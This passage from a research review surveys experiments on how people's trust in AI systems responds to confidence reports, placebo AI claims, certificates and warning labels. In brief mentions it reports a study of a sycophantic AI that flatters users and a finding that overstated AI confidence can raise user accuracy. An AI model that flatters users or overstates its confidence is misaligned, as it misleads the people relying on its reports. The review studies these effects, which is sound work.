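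Other results depend on who seems to be giving the reason. Shymanski and colleagues describe an experiment by Liu in which placebic explanations increased trust when people thought they came from a human, but not when people thought they came from a machine. Lee and others found a similar pattern for perceived bias in a study of online moderation. If this holds generally, the copying-machine result may overstate how people respond to a robot, since part of the effect could come from ordinary politeness.

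Many studies can't help answer this question because they don't test an explanation that carries no information. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), average trust in loan-approval systems was 2.98 without an explanation, 3.51 with a basic one and 4.22 with an interactive one. Novices responded most to the presence of an explanation. But the basic explanation presumably told people something, so the increase from 2.98 to 3.51 could come from its presence, its content or both. For this reason, Eiband and colleagues recommend adding a placebic explanation, which carries no information, as a second baseline.

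### Being told that an AI is helping

Other experiments use a placebo design, as in medicine. The experimenters tell people that an AI will help them with a task, although no AI is running, and compare the results with those from the same task without the claim. The table gives the main results of three such experiments.

| Study | People analysed | Expectation without and with the supposed AI | Performance without and with the supposed AI |
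|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, second experiment | 75 | 21.1 and 24.4 of 40 word puzzles | 60.8% and 61.2% solved |
| Kloft and colleagues, laboratory experiment | 64 (58 for performance) | 130 and 142 of 200 letters, averaged over estimates before and after the task | 89.4% and 90.1% correct; 611 and 604 milliseconds per answer |
| von Felten and colleagues | 28 | 3.6 and 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7 | 5.54 and 5.57 bits per second |

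Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, told participants that an AI would read their stress from a webcam and adjust the difficulty of word puzzles. People expected to solve about three more puzzles with this help, but they solved almost the same number as without it. In an earlier experiment with 255 people, expectations rose significantly for a supposed system that adapted to a person's mistakes, but not for the webcam system.

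In the second experiment, people's ratings of their own performance fell by about 1.3 points on a seven-point scale after they had done the puzzles, whether or not they thought they had help. The gap in favour of the imaginary AI therefore remained after 40 puzzles. This is a counterexample to the simple model given earlier, in which experience gradually weakens a first impression. Supervisors can see a robot fall into a crater, but people doing a puzzle cannot tell whether it would have been harder without help, so experience gave them little reason to revise their first impression.

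von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, tried the same approach with an ordinary computer mouse. They told people that machine learning was smoothing the cursor's movements, or that a sensor under the left hand was adjusting them. Both stories raised expectations by about two points out of seven. After people had used the mouse, their ratings of its usability and of their own workload did not differ significantly between conditions, and neither did their speed or accuracy. Some still told the interviewer that the "AI" mouse felt smoother or faster. With 28 people, the experiment could reliably detect only medium or large effects.

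All these participants had received a false claim. It's reasonable to expect better results from a mouse after a researcher has described how an AI will improve it, so a higher expectation could be report-following, even though the report was inaccurate. To isolate a presence effect, an experimenter would have to keep the supposed AI and change what people hear about it.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, tested whether the description of an AI system changes how well people expect to do with it. Participants had to identify letters that flashed on a screen. Half read that the system was reliable and had improved earlier users' performance. The other half read that it was unreliable and risky, and had worsened performance and increased stress. Both groups expected to do better with the system on, and the description made no clear difference. With only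 about 32 people in each group, though, the study could have missed a moderate effect. People also answered about 1% faster when the screen showed that the AI was active, a real change but far too small to matter to most users.

This result is worrying for confidence reports because people seem to expect a system to help them merely because it is an AI, even when they are told it performs badly. But a follow-up by Kloft and colleagues suggests that many people had not taken in the description. They gave the negative description to 90 people online and made 46 of them answer questions about it correctly before continuing. Those 46 expected the AI to give them about three extra correct answers, which was not clearly different from none, while the others expected about 20. Both groups still expected to be somewhat faster with the AI and to do better overall.

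A one-word label is harder to overlook than a paragraph, and people in the robot experiment took control more often after "bad" reports. The presence effect that Kloft and colleagues found is therefore probably smaller when the unfavourable content is short and clear. Nobody in these three experiments had to decide whether to hand over control, so the results concern expectations and task performance, not reliance.

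### Certificates and labels

A certificate is usually supposed to carry information, unlike a placebic explanation. An outside body has examined the system, or a mathematician has proved something about it. But that information is about the system as a whole and may be useless for deciding about a particular case.

The robot from the first section succeeds on 90% of paved runs and 30% of gravel ones, or 60% overall. A supervisor who expected it to succeed 40% of the time reads an accurate certificate and raises her trust to 0.60 on every run, which matches the robot's overall success rate. But the mean gap between her trust and the robot's ability is still 0.30, because her trust is now closer to its ability on paved runs and further from it on gravel. If she approves runs only when she expects at least a 50% chance of success, she switches from cancelling all of them to approving all of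 them. Although the certificate is informative, it raises her trust by the same amount on every run, just as a presence effect would.

It is unclear whether such labels raise trust in AI. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302, and considered labels a promising way to tell the public that an AI system has passed an audit. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes one study in which labels increased trust in AI and another, by Wischnewski and others, in which they did not.

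The most informative recent test is *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025), which asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it an adviser should invest. Three groups had the same software adviser, but one group's had no label, another's had a certificate from a well-known German inspection agency, and the third's had a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. A fourth group had a human adviser.

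| | No label | Certified | Proved correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| Feeling of understanding the adviser, from 1 to 5 | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 |

The labels did not raise trust, and average trust fell slightly. Calculated from the published averages and spreads, the 95% confidence interval for the proof's effect is about −0.34 to 0.10 points, and the interval for the certificate is similar. The data therefore rule out a rise of more than about an eighth of a standard deviation. That is smaller than the effect in the delivery experiment, if "small" has its usual meaning there.

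The paper's title is a question about whether verification is "decisive for investment behavior", but the differences in investment were not significant either. The labels did make people feel they understood the adviser better. A supervisor may therefore feel better informed by a machine's report without trusting the machine more.

Tausch and colleagues then told each participant how the investment had turned out. People who read that it had gained 10% a year trusted the adviser far more than people who read that it had lost 3% a year (*d* = 1.25), even though the text partly attributed the result to the market. As in the robot experiment, outcomes affected trust ratings much more than assurances did.

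The money was imaginary, and Tausch and colleagues suspect that many participants didn't know what a formal proof of software involves. The description of the certified adviser also warned that certification did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. Advertisers would rarely include such a warning, so the experiment may underestimate how much an ordinary badge would raise trust.

Another possible explanation is a "trust tipping point", an idea from research on website seals. Tausch and colleagues describe it as a threshold above which a seal adds nothing because people already trust the site enough. *Bridging the Communication Gap* instead describes labels as working best for moderately trustworthy systems and less well at both extremes. Either version would complicate comparisons between experiments, because the same label could raise trust in an unfamiliar robot but not in a familiar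 one.

People may also misread what a certificate covers. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor of an online seal that certified a shop's business and security practices. Shoppers took the seal as a sign that the products were good. Similarly, a supervisor might read a certificate for a robot's collision avoidance as evidence that it will reach its goal.

Labels can also be unfavourable, which makes them more like a self-confidence report that can read "bad". *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people and a sycophantic AI system, one that flatters its users and agrees with them too readily. A label that only disclosed that the system was an AI had no detectable effect on people's views of it. With about 650 people in each group, the experiment had roughly a 77% chance of detecting an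 effect of *d* = 0.15. Labels that warned of the sycophancy lowered trust in the system's performance by *d* = 0.11 and in its morals by slightly more, but had little effect on whether its advice swayed people.

Here the label's wording affected trust ratings, but simply having a label did not. However, each person saw only one label, which never changed, and it warned about the system in general without marking any particular answer as bad. A robot's "bad" report is about the run the supervisor is about to approve, and the supervisor has an obvious way to respond. This may be why it affected behaviour when these warnings barely did.

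### When it makes sense to respond to an assurance's presence

Israelsen and colleagues call increases in trust from the mere presence of assurances "superficial", but that is too harsh if capable and honest systems are more likely to give assurances. Economists call this signalling. The maker of a product knows more about it than the buyer does, so the buyer can learn from what the maker chooses to disclose. Tausch and colleagues use the same theory to explain why certificates might work.

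Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, shows how large a response would be reasonable. Let *g* be the share of robots that are good, *h* the probability that a good robot comes with confidence reports, and *l* the probability that a poor one does. Then

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{reports}) = \frac{gh}{gh+(1-g)l}$$

Suppose that half of all robots are good, and that 80% of good robots and 40% of poor ones give reports. A supervisor who learns that her robot gives reports should raise her estimate that it is good from 50% to 67%, before she reads any of them. If good robots succeed on 90% of their runs and poor ones on 50%, the success rate she expects from her robot should rise from 70% to about 77%. If she learns instead that it gives no reports, the rate she expects should fall to 60%.

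The argument depends on *h* being greater than *l*. A line of text above a map is easy to add, so if reports increase sales, the makers of poor robots will add them too. Once *h* equals *l*, the presence of a report is no evidence of quality. Tausch and colleagues cite Liao and Sundar's suggestion that people have evolved to favour signals that are reliable and take effort to produce. A mathematical proof is one such signal, since it takes a great deal of computation and is hard to fake. Yet people trusted the adviser with the proof no more than the one with the certificate or the one with neither. They may not have understood the proof, but in that case they weren't judging assurances by how hard they are to fake.

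Random assignment also removes the link between quality and assurances. In the delivery experiment, every group had the same truck, so a participant who trusted it more because it gave reports would have been wrong. But she might have been applying a rule that is sensible outside the laboratory. A presence effect in an experiment therefore does not prove that people are gullible.

Even where the rule is sound, the existence of a reporting system should raise the supervisor's trust only once, because it is evidence about the robot as a whole. Seeing more reports doesn't add to that evidence, so any further change in her trust should come from the content of the reports and the outcomes of the runs. If a report reads "bad", the rule doesn't justify approving the run just because there is a report on the screen.

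Unfavourable reports can make a robot's reports more credible. A robot that always reports "good" might have been built to impress customers. A maker interested only in sales would avoid building one that sometimes reports "bad", because those reports lose approvals. After a "bad" report, a supervisor could reasonably trust the robot's later reports more, even while trusting that run less.

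## Does accurate confidence work better than inaccurate confidence?

People usually decide better when a machine's stated confidence is accurate, but largely because they follow it whether or not it is accurate. Some experiments give everyone a confidence report and vary its accuracy. Others hold the machine's performance fixed and change only its self-assessment. Both designs test the effect of a report's content better than a comparison with no report does, because every participant sees a report and any effect of its mere presence should be the same in every condition.

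These designs are less good at separating report-following from ability tracking. In the earlier model of trust, *T* = *b* + *pS* + *fR* + *aQ*, suppose that one set of reports is always right, so that *R* = *Q*, and another is always wrong, so that *R* = −*Q*. The difference in trust between high-ability and low-ability runs is then

$$\text{accurate reports: } 2(a+f), \qquad \text{reversed reports: } 2(a-f)$$

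Subtracting the second from the first leaves 4*f*, because the presence effect *p* and ability tracking *a* cancel. An advantage of accurate over inaccurate confidence therefore measures report-following.

### When confident advice is wrong

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's advice labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The "AI" was a script that got 10 of the puzzles right. That was still better than most participants, since people in a pilot study got only about 26% right.

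The script also set the confidence labels. On eight puzzles the label was calibrated, meaning right advice came with high confidence or wrong advice with low confidence. On seven it was miscalibrated, with either overconfident wrong advice or underconfident right advice. On the other five, the advice came with medium confidence. Every participant saw all these combinations.

Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones (0 to 4). Overconfident wrong advice led people to abandon right answers, which Fregosi and colleagues measure as automation bias. Underconfident right advice led people to keep their wrong answers, which Fregosi and colleagues call conservatism bias. For both measures, a value above 1 means the harmful response was more common than the helpful one.

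| | Calibrated | Miscalibrated | High confidence | Medium confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which people used the advice well | 47% | 25% | 49% | 43% | 27% |
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 | 0.53 | 1.44 | 5.96 |
| Usefulness, from 1 to 4 | 2.21 | 2.09 | 2.48 | 2.24 | 1.87 |

The table also shows why this is evidence that people followed the confidence reports. Automation bias concerns only wrong advice. Wrong advice with a calibrated label is the same as wrong advice with low confidence, so the two columns cover the same puzzles and both show 0.14. Miscalibrated wrong advice has high confidence, and both columns show 0.46. Someone who just followed the labels would have done well on the calibrated puzzles and badly on the miscalibrated ones.

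Following the labels was about as good as tossing a coin, because they correctly indicated whether to trust the advice on eight of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label. Fregosi and colleagues describe no feedback after each puzzle, so participants had little chance to learn how unreliable the labels were. The first three puzzles also contained no wrong or miscalibrated advice, which may have made a good first impression. The result is close to that of the robot experiment, in which people followed random reports.

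The 20-point gain probably overstates what ordinary calibration could achieve. A calibrated machine that reports 80% confidence is still wrong one time in five, whereas the calibrated labels in this experiment never misled anyone. All participants also saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so some of the difference between calibrated and miscalibrated advice could come from the puzzles themselves.

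Participants rated the advice as slightly more useful when its label was calibrated (*p* = 0.002). Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed a mismatch between confidence and correctness, even if they couldn't have described it. That would be a form of ability tracking. But the difference was only 0.12 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.61 between high and low confidence, and it could also reflect a different mix of high and low labels in the two sets of puzzles.

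### The same classifier with better self-assessment

In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) kept a machine's performance fixed and changed how it estimated its confidence. The machine classified photographs of animals and vehicles correctly 80% of the time. One version used the probability that the classifier assigned to its chosen label, a common but often overconfident measure. The other used a second neural network trained to output 1 when the classifier was right and 0 when it was wrong.

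For each of 50 photographs, the machine requested help if its confidence was below a threshold, and otherwise reported that no help was needed. Participants had five seconds to decide whether to take over. They saw the machine's label and confidence only after that, and then rated their trust. Each participant worked with both versions.

| First round, average per session | Label probability | Trained self-assessment |
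|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary takeovers | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Machine errors that the participant let through | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Trust was about 34% higher with the trained self-assessment in the first round and about 52% higher in the second. Decisions also improved greatly. The averages in the table correspond to a rise from about 0.8 to 2.0 in *d′*, the sensitivity measure from the earlier section. There was no general shift towards leaving the machine alone.

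But participants decided before they saw the machine's label, so they had little to go on except its request. They could have noticed that it got aeroplanes right only half the time, but both versions had this weakness. Participants therefore seem to have made better decisions because they followed the machine's reports and those reports were more accurate.

The rise in trust is harder to classify. The classifier was no better at labelling photographs, so trust in its labels should not have risen. But its requests for help were better, and participants may reasonably have counted that as part of its ability. They also saw a running team score, which lost points for unnecessary takeovers and missed errors. The averages imply final scores of about 87 with the trained self-assessment and 72 without it, so participants may have trusted the machine more because they were scoring well with it.

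Each round had only eight participants, all engineers and scientists at the company that developed the system. An effect as large as the published *d* of 1.93 is unlikely to be pure chance, but its size is very uncertain. The self-assessment changed both the displayed confidence and the requests for help, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

An earlier experiment with an image classifier found no such rise. In *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier* (Ingram, Moreton and colleagues, 2021), 74 people checked the labels that a classifier gave to 160 images. The classifier displayed its confidence as a colour, a percentage or a bar graph, or not at all. Average trust was 44.7 out of 100 without confidence information and 47.5 with the percentage, the highest of any display. The differences between displays were not significant (*p* = 0.18), although most participants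 said they preferred to see the confidence.

Trust depended far more on whether the label was right:

| | Clear image | Blurred and cropped image |
|---|---|---|
| Right label | 72 | 51 |
| Wrong label | 24 | 36 |

This is ability tracking, at least for single labels. Participants could see that "dog" was correct for a clear picture of a dog, and they were less sure when the picture was blurred. Displaying confidence did not widen the gap between right and wrong labels, even on blurred images, where it should have been most useful.

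Warmsley and colleagues suggest that Ingram's team found no increase because the classifier's confidence was based on label probability, which is unreliable. That is plausible, but the experiments differed in other ways. Ingram's participants saw each label before they judged it, so they needed the confidence less. The classifier in Ingram's experiment was also wrong half the time and never asked for help.

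A cleaner test would vary accuracy and confidence separately. *Are you sure about that?* (Capiola, Harris and colleagues, 2026) did this, according to a summary in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (Harris, Capiola and colleagues, 2025). Novices rated a classifier least trustworthy when it performed badly but was highly confident, and they also did worst when working with it. Confidence mattered less when the classifier performed well. If people had only followed confidence, they would have trusted the poorly performing classifier more when its confidence was high, so this result suggests they tracked its ability to some extent.

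### A model that learns where it goes wrong

A confidence score doesn't explain why a prediction might be wrong. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) built a system whose self-assessment was easier to explain. Its main model used details such as age, education and occupation to predict whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. They then trained a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple questions, to predict where the main model would be wrong. The tree grouped similar people, and the display showed the main model's accuracy for the relevant group, such as 82.5%.

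The 272 participants each made 40 predictions. The main model's suggestions were the same in every condition with AI help, and 32 of the 40 were right.

| What participants saw | Average score | Right answers out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | 31.2 |
| Suggestion | 79.0% | 31.6 |
| Suggestion and overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% | 31.8 |
| Suggestion and confidence in it | 82.5% | 33.0 |
| Suggestion and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 32.6 |

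The group that knew only the overall accuracy is a useful control because its members also had an assurance, but the same one for every case. Information about each case raised the score by another two or three points. This suggests that the content of the information mattered, though the difference falls just short of significance, judging by the published standard errors. Both groups with case-by-case information did significantly better than the group without AI.

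Behzad and colleagues also chose the model's eight errors so that its confidence was suitably low on four and misleadingly high on the other four. All eight suggestions were wrong, so correctness could not explain any difference in how often people accepted them.

Displaying the model's confidence alongside a wrong suggestion multiplied the odds that people would accept it by about 2.8 when the model was overconfident, and cut those odds by about 40% when its confidence was suitably low, compared with displaying the suggestion alone. Displaying the model's accuracy for similar people had much the same effects, multiplying the odds by 1.9 when the model was overconfident and cutting them by 45% when its confidence was suitably low. Behzad and colleagues describe the accuracy display as calibrating trust slightly better, but the two displays did not differ significantly.

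This is some of the clearest evidence that people follow a model's confidence reports. Participants relied more on wrong suggestions when the reported confidence was higher and less when it was lower. Across all eight errors, these increases and decreases roughly cancelled out, so the displays did not significantly change how often people accepted bad advice. Accuracy improved because people accepted good advice more often. Participants' ratings of their trust in the model did not differ significantly between groups.

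### When the user has nothing better to offer

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that people's decisions need not improve when they rely on a machine more in cases where it is likely to be right. Their 72 participants also predicted whether people's incomes exceeded $50,000. Half of them saw how often the model was right on similar people. The model's confidence was well calibrated.

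Without the confidence information, participants switched to the model's answer about equally often whatever the model's confidence. With the information, they switched much more often when its confidence was above 80%. The same happened when participants had to hand over the decision without seeing the model's answer. Since they couldn't tell when the model was likely to be right without the report, the improvement again seems to come from following the report.

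Yet displaying confidence did not significantly change the accuracy of participants' final answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overlapping errors. Cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, and participants were less accurate than the model at every confidence level, averaging 65% on their own against the model's 75%.

A little algebra shows why this matters. Suppose a person accepts the machine's answer when its confidence is high and uses her own when it is low. Let *q* be the share of low-confidence cases, *m* the machine's accuracy on them and *h* the person's. The gain over simply letting the machine decide everything is

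$$\text{gain} = q(h-m)$$

If a machine has low confidence in half its cases and gets 55% of those right, handing them to a person who also gets 55% right doesn't change overall accuracy. A person who gets 75% right raises it by 10 percentage points, and one who gets 45% right lowers it by 5. The machine's confidence is equally well calibrated in all three examples, so the benefit depends on whether the person has information that the machine lacks.

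Zhang and colleagues tried to create such an advantage. They trained one version of the model without marital status, the most important attribute, and told its users that they had this extra information. This made no significant difference. But the model was still 83% accurate without marital status, compared with 84% with it, so the extra information gave people little to add.

The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest improvement, with 36 people seeing confidence information and 36 not. Behzad and colleagues later found such an improvement on a similar task. Their participants averaged 78% accuracy alone and the model was right 80% of the time, but people who saw the model's confidence reached 82.5%, or one more right answer in every 40 cases than the model alone.

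Unlike the participants in these experiments, a robot's supervisor can cancel the run when the robot reports low confidence. Canceling can be worthwhile even if she is not a better driver than the robot. Confidence reports may therefore be more useful for deciding whether to act than for choosing between two answers.

### When the machine's confidence clashes with the user's own

A person may have useful knowledge but be unable to combine it with the machine's confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this with a card game and 703 participants, 302 of whom only supplied data for adjusting the AI. In each of 24 rounds, the game drew one card at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 of the cards and guessed the colour of the drawn card. They then saw the AI's estimate of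 the chance that the drawn card was red, and could guess again.

The AI's confidence estimate was perfectly calibrated by design, and the experimenters varied how well it aligned with the participants' own confidence. Alignment fails when the person and the AI are both more confident of red in one case than in a second, but red is actually more likely in the second.

Suppose the AI states a 60% chance of red for each of two piles, one 80% red and the other 40% red. Across both piles, the drawn card is red 60% of the time, so the estimate is calibrated. If the participant sees a fair sample from each pile, she can guess red for the first and black for the second and be right 70% of the time.

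In the least aligned group, however, the game showed people too few red cards from the redder pile and too many from the other. A participant in that group might feel surer of red for the pile that is only 40% red. If she follows that feeling, she will guess red for that pile and black for the redder one, and be right only 30% of the time. Her best sensible strategy is to ignore the feeling and guess red for both piles, which makes her right 60% of the time. Perfect calibration doesn't help her do better, because it guarantees only that the estimate is right on average over both piles.

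The results agreed with this reasoning. Participants whose first guess was not the best one went on to make the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often in the two better-aligned groups than in the least aligned group. The AI in the least aligned group was therefore the least helpful, even though it had the lowest measured calibration error, at 0.036 compared with 0.055 and 0.090 in the other groups.

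One remedy is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI's estimate separately for each level of the person's own confidence. In the invented example, the AI would display 80% when she felt unsure of red and 40% when she felt sure. Multicalibration reduced the alignment error in the experiment but improved people's guesses by only about 2 percentage points. It also requires data on how confident people feel, which a robot's designer would have to collect from supervisors in advance.

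Part of the main result may have a simpler cause. In the least aligned group, the cards people saw were biased towards the AI's estimate, so the AI disagreed with their first guess less often and had fewer chances to correct it. This resembles the overlap in Zhang's experiment. On average, people's final guesses followed both the AI's estimate and their own confidence. This experiment contained no false estimates, so it can't show whether people would have followed those as readily.

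### When people discount an accurate probability

Calibration can also fail to help because people don't take stated probabilities at face value. They tend to treat very likely events as less likely than they are, and very unlikely events as more likely. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* tested a correction that deliberately miscalibrates the stated probabilities so that people's impressions will be accurate. For example, if people act on a stated 90% as though it were 80%, the corrected system states 90% when the true chance is 80%.

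In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, people decided whether to approve loans. Ordinary calibration cut the rain model's average calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008, but people's decisions moved closer to the forecasts only when the calibrated probabilities were also corrected. Trust ratings did not differ noticeably between the methods.

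The study measured the correlation between decisions and forecasts, which directly reflects how closely participants followed the reports. One group saw similar probabilities but random outcomes, and its decisions followed the forecasts less closely, so seeing the results also had some influence.

In 2022, Vodrahalli and colleagues found that an AI that overstated its confidence could improve people's final accuracy. This makes sense when people are too reluctant to accept advice from a system that is usually right. But overstating confidence is risky for a robot because it also makes the robot's wrong reports more persuasive, as the logic puzzles showed.

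### Telling people where the machine is weak

Some displays are meant to explain a machine's limits as well as its confidence. Harris and colleagues asked 130 people to monitor a classifier that could recognise only cats and dogs. It mislabelled 5 of the 15 images in each round, and each error had a yellow border, which meant low confidence. One group saw errors on cats and dogs, while the other saw errors on other animals, such as squirrels.

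People who saw low confidence on unfamiliar animals rated their understanding of the classifier higher than the other group did (3.18 vs. 2.85 out of 5, *d* = 0.37). Their ratings of its performance and their willingness to rely on it were not significantly higher. They worked slightly faster but corrected fewer errors (4.25 vs. 4.57 out of 5).

Harris and colleagues suggest that a classifier with such understandable errors may have made people complacent, or that the small difference in performance was due to chance. Complacency doesn't explain this very well, since the yellow borders marked every error and someone who checked only those images could have corrected them all. Whatever the cause, understanding the machine better did not lead to better corrections. The borders matched the errors perfectly in both groups, so the experiment can't show whether people were following the machine's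 reports or tracking its ability. Many participants also checked images with green borders, which suggests they weren't relying on the borders alone.

Advance warnings have had little effect either. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, 418 people in the UK judged an AI's predictions about skin lesions, each shown with a reliability score. Before they began, one group saw examples of how slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction. This group rated individual predictions differently from people who had seen no examples, but the effect on calibration was significant in only about half of the analyses. The examples had no effect on general trust in the system once the analysis accounted for differences between participants.

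The particular set of 15 predictions that participants saw seemed to matter far more than the introductory information. The set explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between their trust and the AI's performance, compared with about 3% for the introductory information. The paper interprets this as a sign that participants noticed how good the predictions were, which would be ability tracking. But the AI's accuracy differed from set to set, so the gap would have differed even if everyone had given the same rating every time. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves. Calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases, as expected given that participants never found out which lesions were cancerous.

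## Does seeing a machine's results correct trust in its stated confidence?

Seeing results often corrects people's trust in a machine's stated confidence, provided the results come quickly and there are enough of them. A supervisor who sees how each run ended can learn how able the robot is and, by comparing the results with the reports, how far to believe the reports. If runs rated "good" keep failing, she can start to discount that rating. Following the reports then becomes a way of tracking the robot's ability, because her trust depends on how reliable the reports have been.

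In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people don't see results. In their third experiment, 420 students answered science and logic questions and then received an AI system's advice on five of them. The researchers secretly made the system argue for either the right answer on all of the first four questions or the wrong answer on all four. On the fifth, it always argued for the wrong answer, although students had already answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%. Some students chatted with the system, while others saw only a one-line hint. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer.

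| Advice on the first four questions | Results shown | Results not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, always right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| One-line hint, always right | 25% | 19% |
| One-line hint, always wrong | 6% | 16% |

Students who saw the results relied much more on a system with a good record, while the record made no significant difference for students who didn't see them. But the good record also made students easier to mislead on the fifth question. The hints contained no confidence level, so the experiment concerns trust in advice rather than in stated confidence, but a one-line hint is otherwise fairly similar to a robot's report.

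Supervisors who can't see a machine's results may not be able to rely on their own judgement to check its stated confidence. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's stated confidence, and that this shift could persist after the AI was no longer involved. Immediate feedback on their decisions weakened the effect.

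### Learning what a confidence score means

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) is the most direct test of whether people can learn to correct a machine's confidence. Its 200 participants each watched 50 one-second animations of coloured dots. After each one, they saw an AI's answer to which colour had the most dots, along with its stated confidence, and judged whether the answer was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the stated confidence was the only clue. Participants immediately learned whether their judgement was correct.

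The AI was right half the time in every condition, but the meaning of its confidence varied.

| Condition | When the AI was usually right | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Confidence above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Confidence above about 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Confidence above about 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Confidence below 50% | 42% | 69% |

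People got better at telling the overconfident AI's right answers from its wrong ones, rather than just becoming more sceptical of it. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end, when they also accepted 92% of its right ones. In the reversed condition, they first followed the AI's confidence and did worse than chance. Their hit and false-alarm rates imply that *d′* rose from about −0.4 to 1.0, compared with 0.6 to 2.2 in the standard condition.

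Li and Steyvers explained the learning with a model in which a person converts the stated confidence, *c*, into her own estimate, *v*, of the chance that the AI is right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here *b* is her baseline trust and *w* is her sensitivity to the AI's confidence, which plays much the same role as report-following in the earlier model. After each result, she adjusts both in proportion to her surprise. This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model of learning from prediction errors:

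$$b\leftarrow b+\alpha_b(g-v),\qquad w\leftarrow w+\alpha_w(g-v)\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The result *g* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the two *α* terms are learning rates. Li and Steyvers estimated separate rates for right and wrong answers.

The average participant started with *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69, so she took a stated confidence of 90% to mean an 89% chance that the AI was right. If the AI then made a mistake at 90% confidence, the average learning rates for mistakes in the overconfident condition (0.46 for *b* and 0.05 for *w*) would lower *b* to 0.19 and *w* to 0.59. The next time the AI stated 90%, she would give it an 82% chance of being right.

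Over 50 trials, baseline trust fell to −1.9 in the overconfident condition and rose to 2.5 in the underconfident one. Sensitivity to confidence rose to between 2.7 and 2.9 in every condition except the reversed one. By the end, people would have treated a stated confidence of about two-thirds from the overconfident AI as 50%, so they had corrected most of its bias. The model's predictions matched 75% of individual judgements.

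Reversal was much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers classed 44% of people in that condition as non-learners because they judged no more than 60% of the last 20 answers correctly. In each of the other conditions, fewer than 15% failed this test. Learners ended with an average sensitivity of −2.15, so they had learned to treat high confidence as a sign of error. Non-learners ended at almost exactly zero. On average, they had stopped following the AI's confidence but had not learned to use it in reverse.

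The experiment made learning unusually easy. Even in the standard condition, the AI's stated confidence was not calibrated in the ordinary sense. According to the published distributions, the AI was right about 96% of the time when it stated 60% confidence, and about 4% of the time when it stated 40%. Participants therefore only had to find the confidence level that separated mostly right answers from mostly wrong ones, and a perfect judge could have got 97% of trials right. A real robot's confidence levels on good and bad runs overlap much more. Participants also had nothing else to attend to, and Li and Steyvers acknowledge that learning would probably be harder with delayed feedback or none.

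People learned less in an earlier experiment with supposedly human advisers. In *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* (Stanciu and Fiser, 2022), 60 people watched pairs of advisers make 120 decisions and saw each adviser's confidence and the right answer. They then chose between advisers who disagreed. When one adviser was more accurate but no more confident, people favoured that adviser by about 13 points of confidence, close to the ideal of 15. When the advisers were equally accurate but one understated his confidence, people should have favoured him by 15 points. Instead, they favoured the other adviser by about 4. They also made no consistent correction for an overconfident adviser.

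These people had learned how accurate the advisers were but not how to interpret the advisers' confidence. One plausible reason for the difference is that they only watched and had two advisers to keep track of, whereas Li and Steyvers's participants had to predict whether the AI was right and then saw their own mistakes.

### When confidence competes with accuracy

A supervisor may also know how often a machine succeeds overall. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, gave 1,224 people the profiles of speed daters and asked them to predict whether each dater would want to see the other person again. A model offered its prediction and its confidence. The experiment varied three things:

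- the model's confidence, which was between 50% and 80% on every case or between 80% and 100% on every case
- its stated accuracy on earlier data, 60% or 90%
- its observed accuracy on the experiment's first 20 cases, 55% or 95%

Participants learned the observed accuracy, a single figure, only after those 20 cases. They then judged another 20, on which every version of the model made the same predictions. The table gives the effect (Cohen's *d*) of each higher value on these later cases.

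| Measure | Confidence | Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy |
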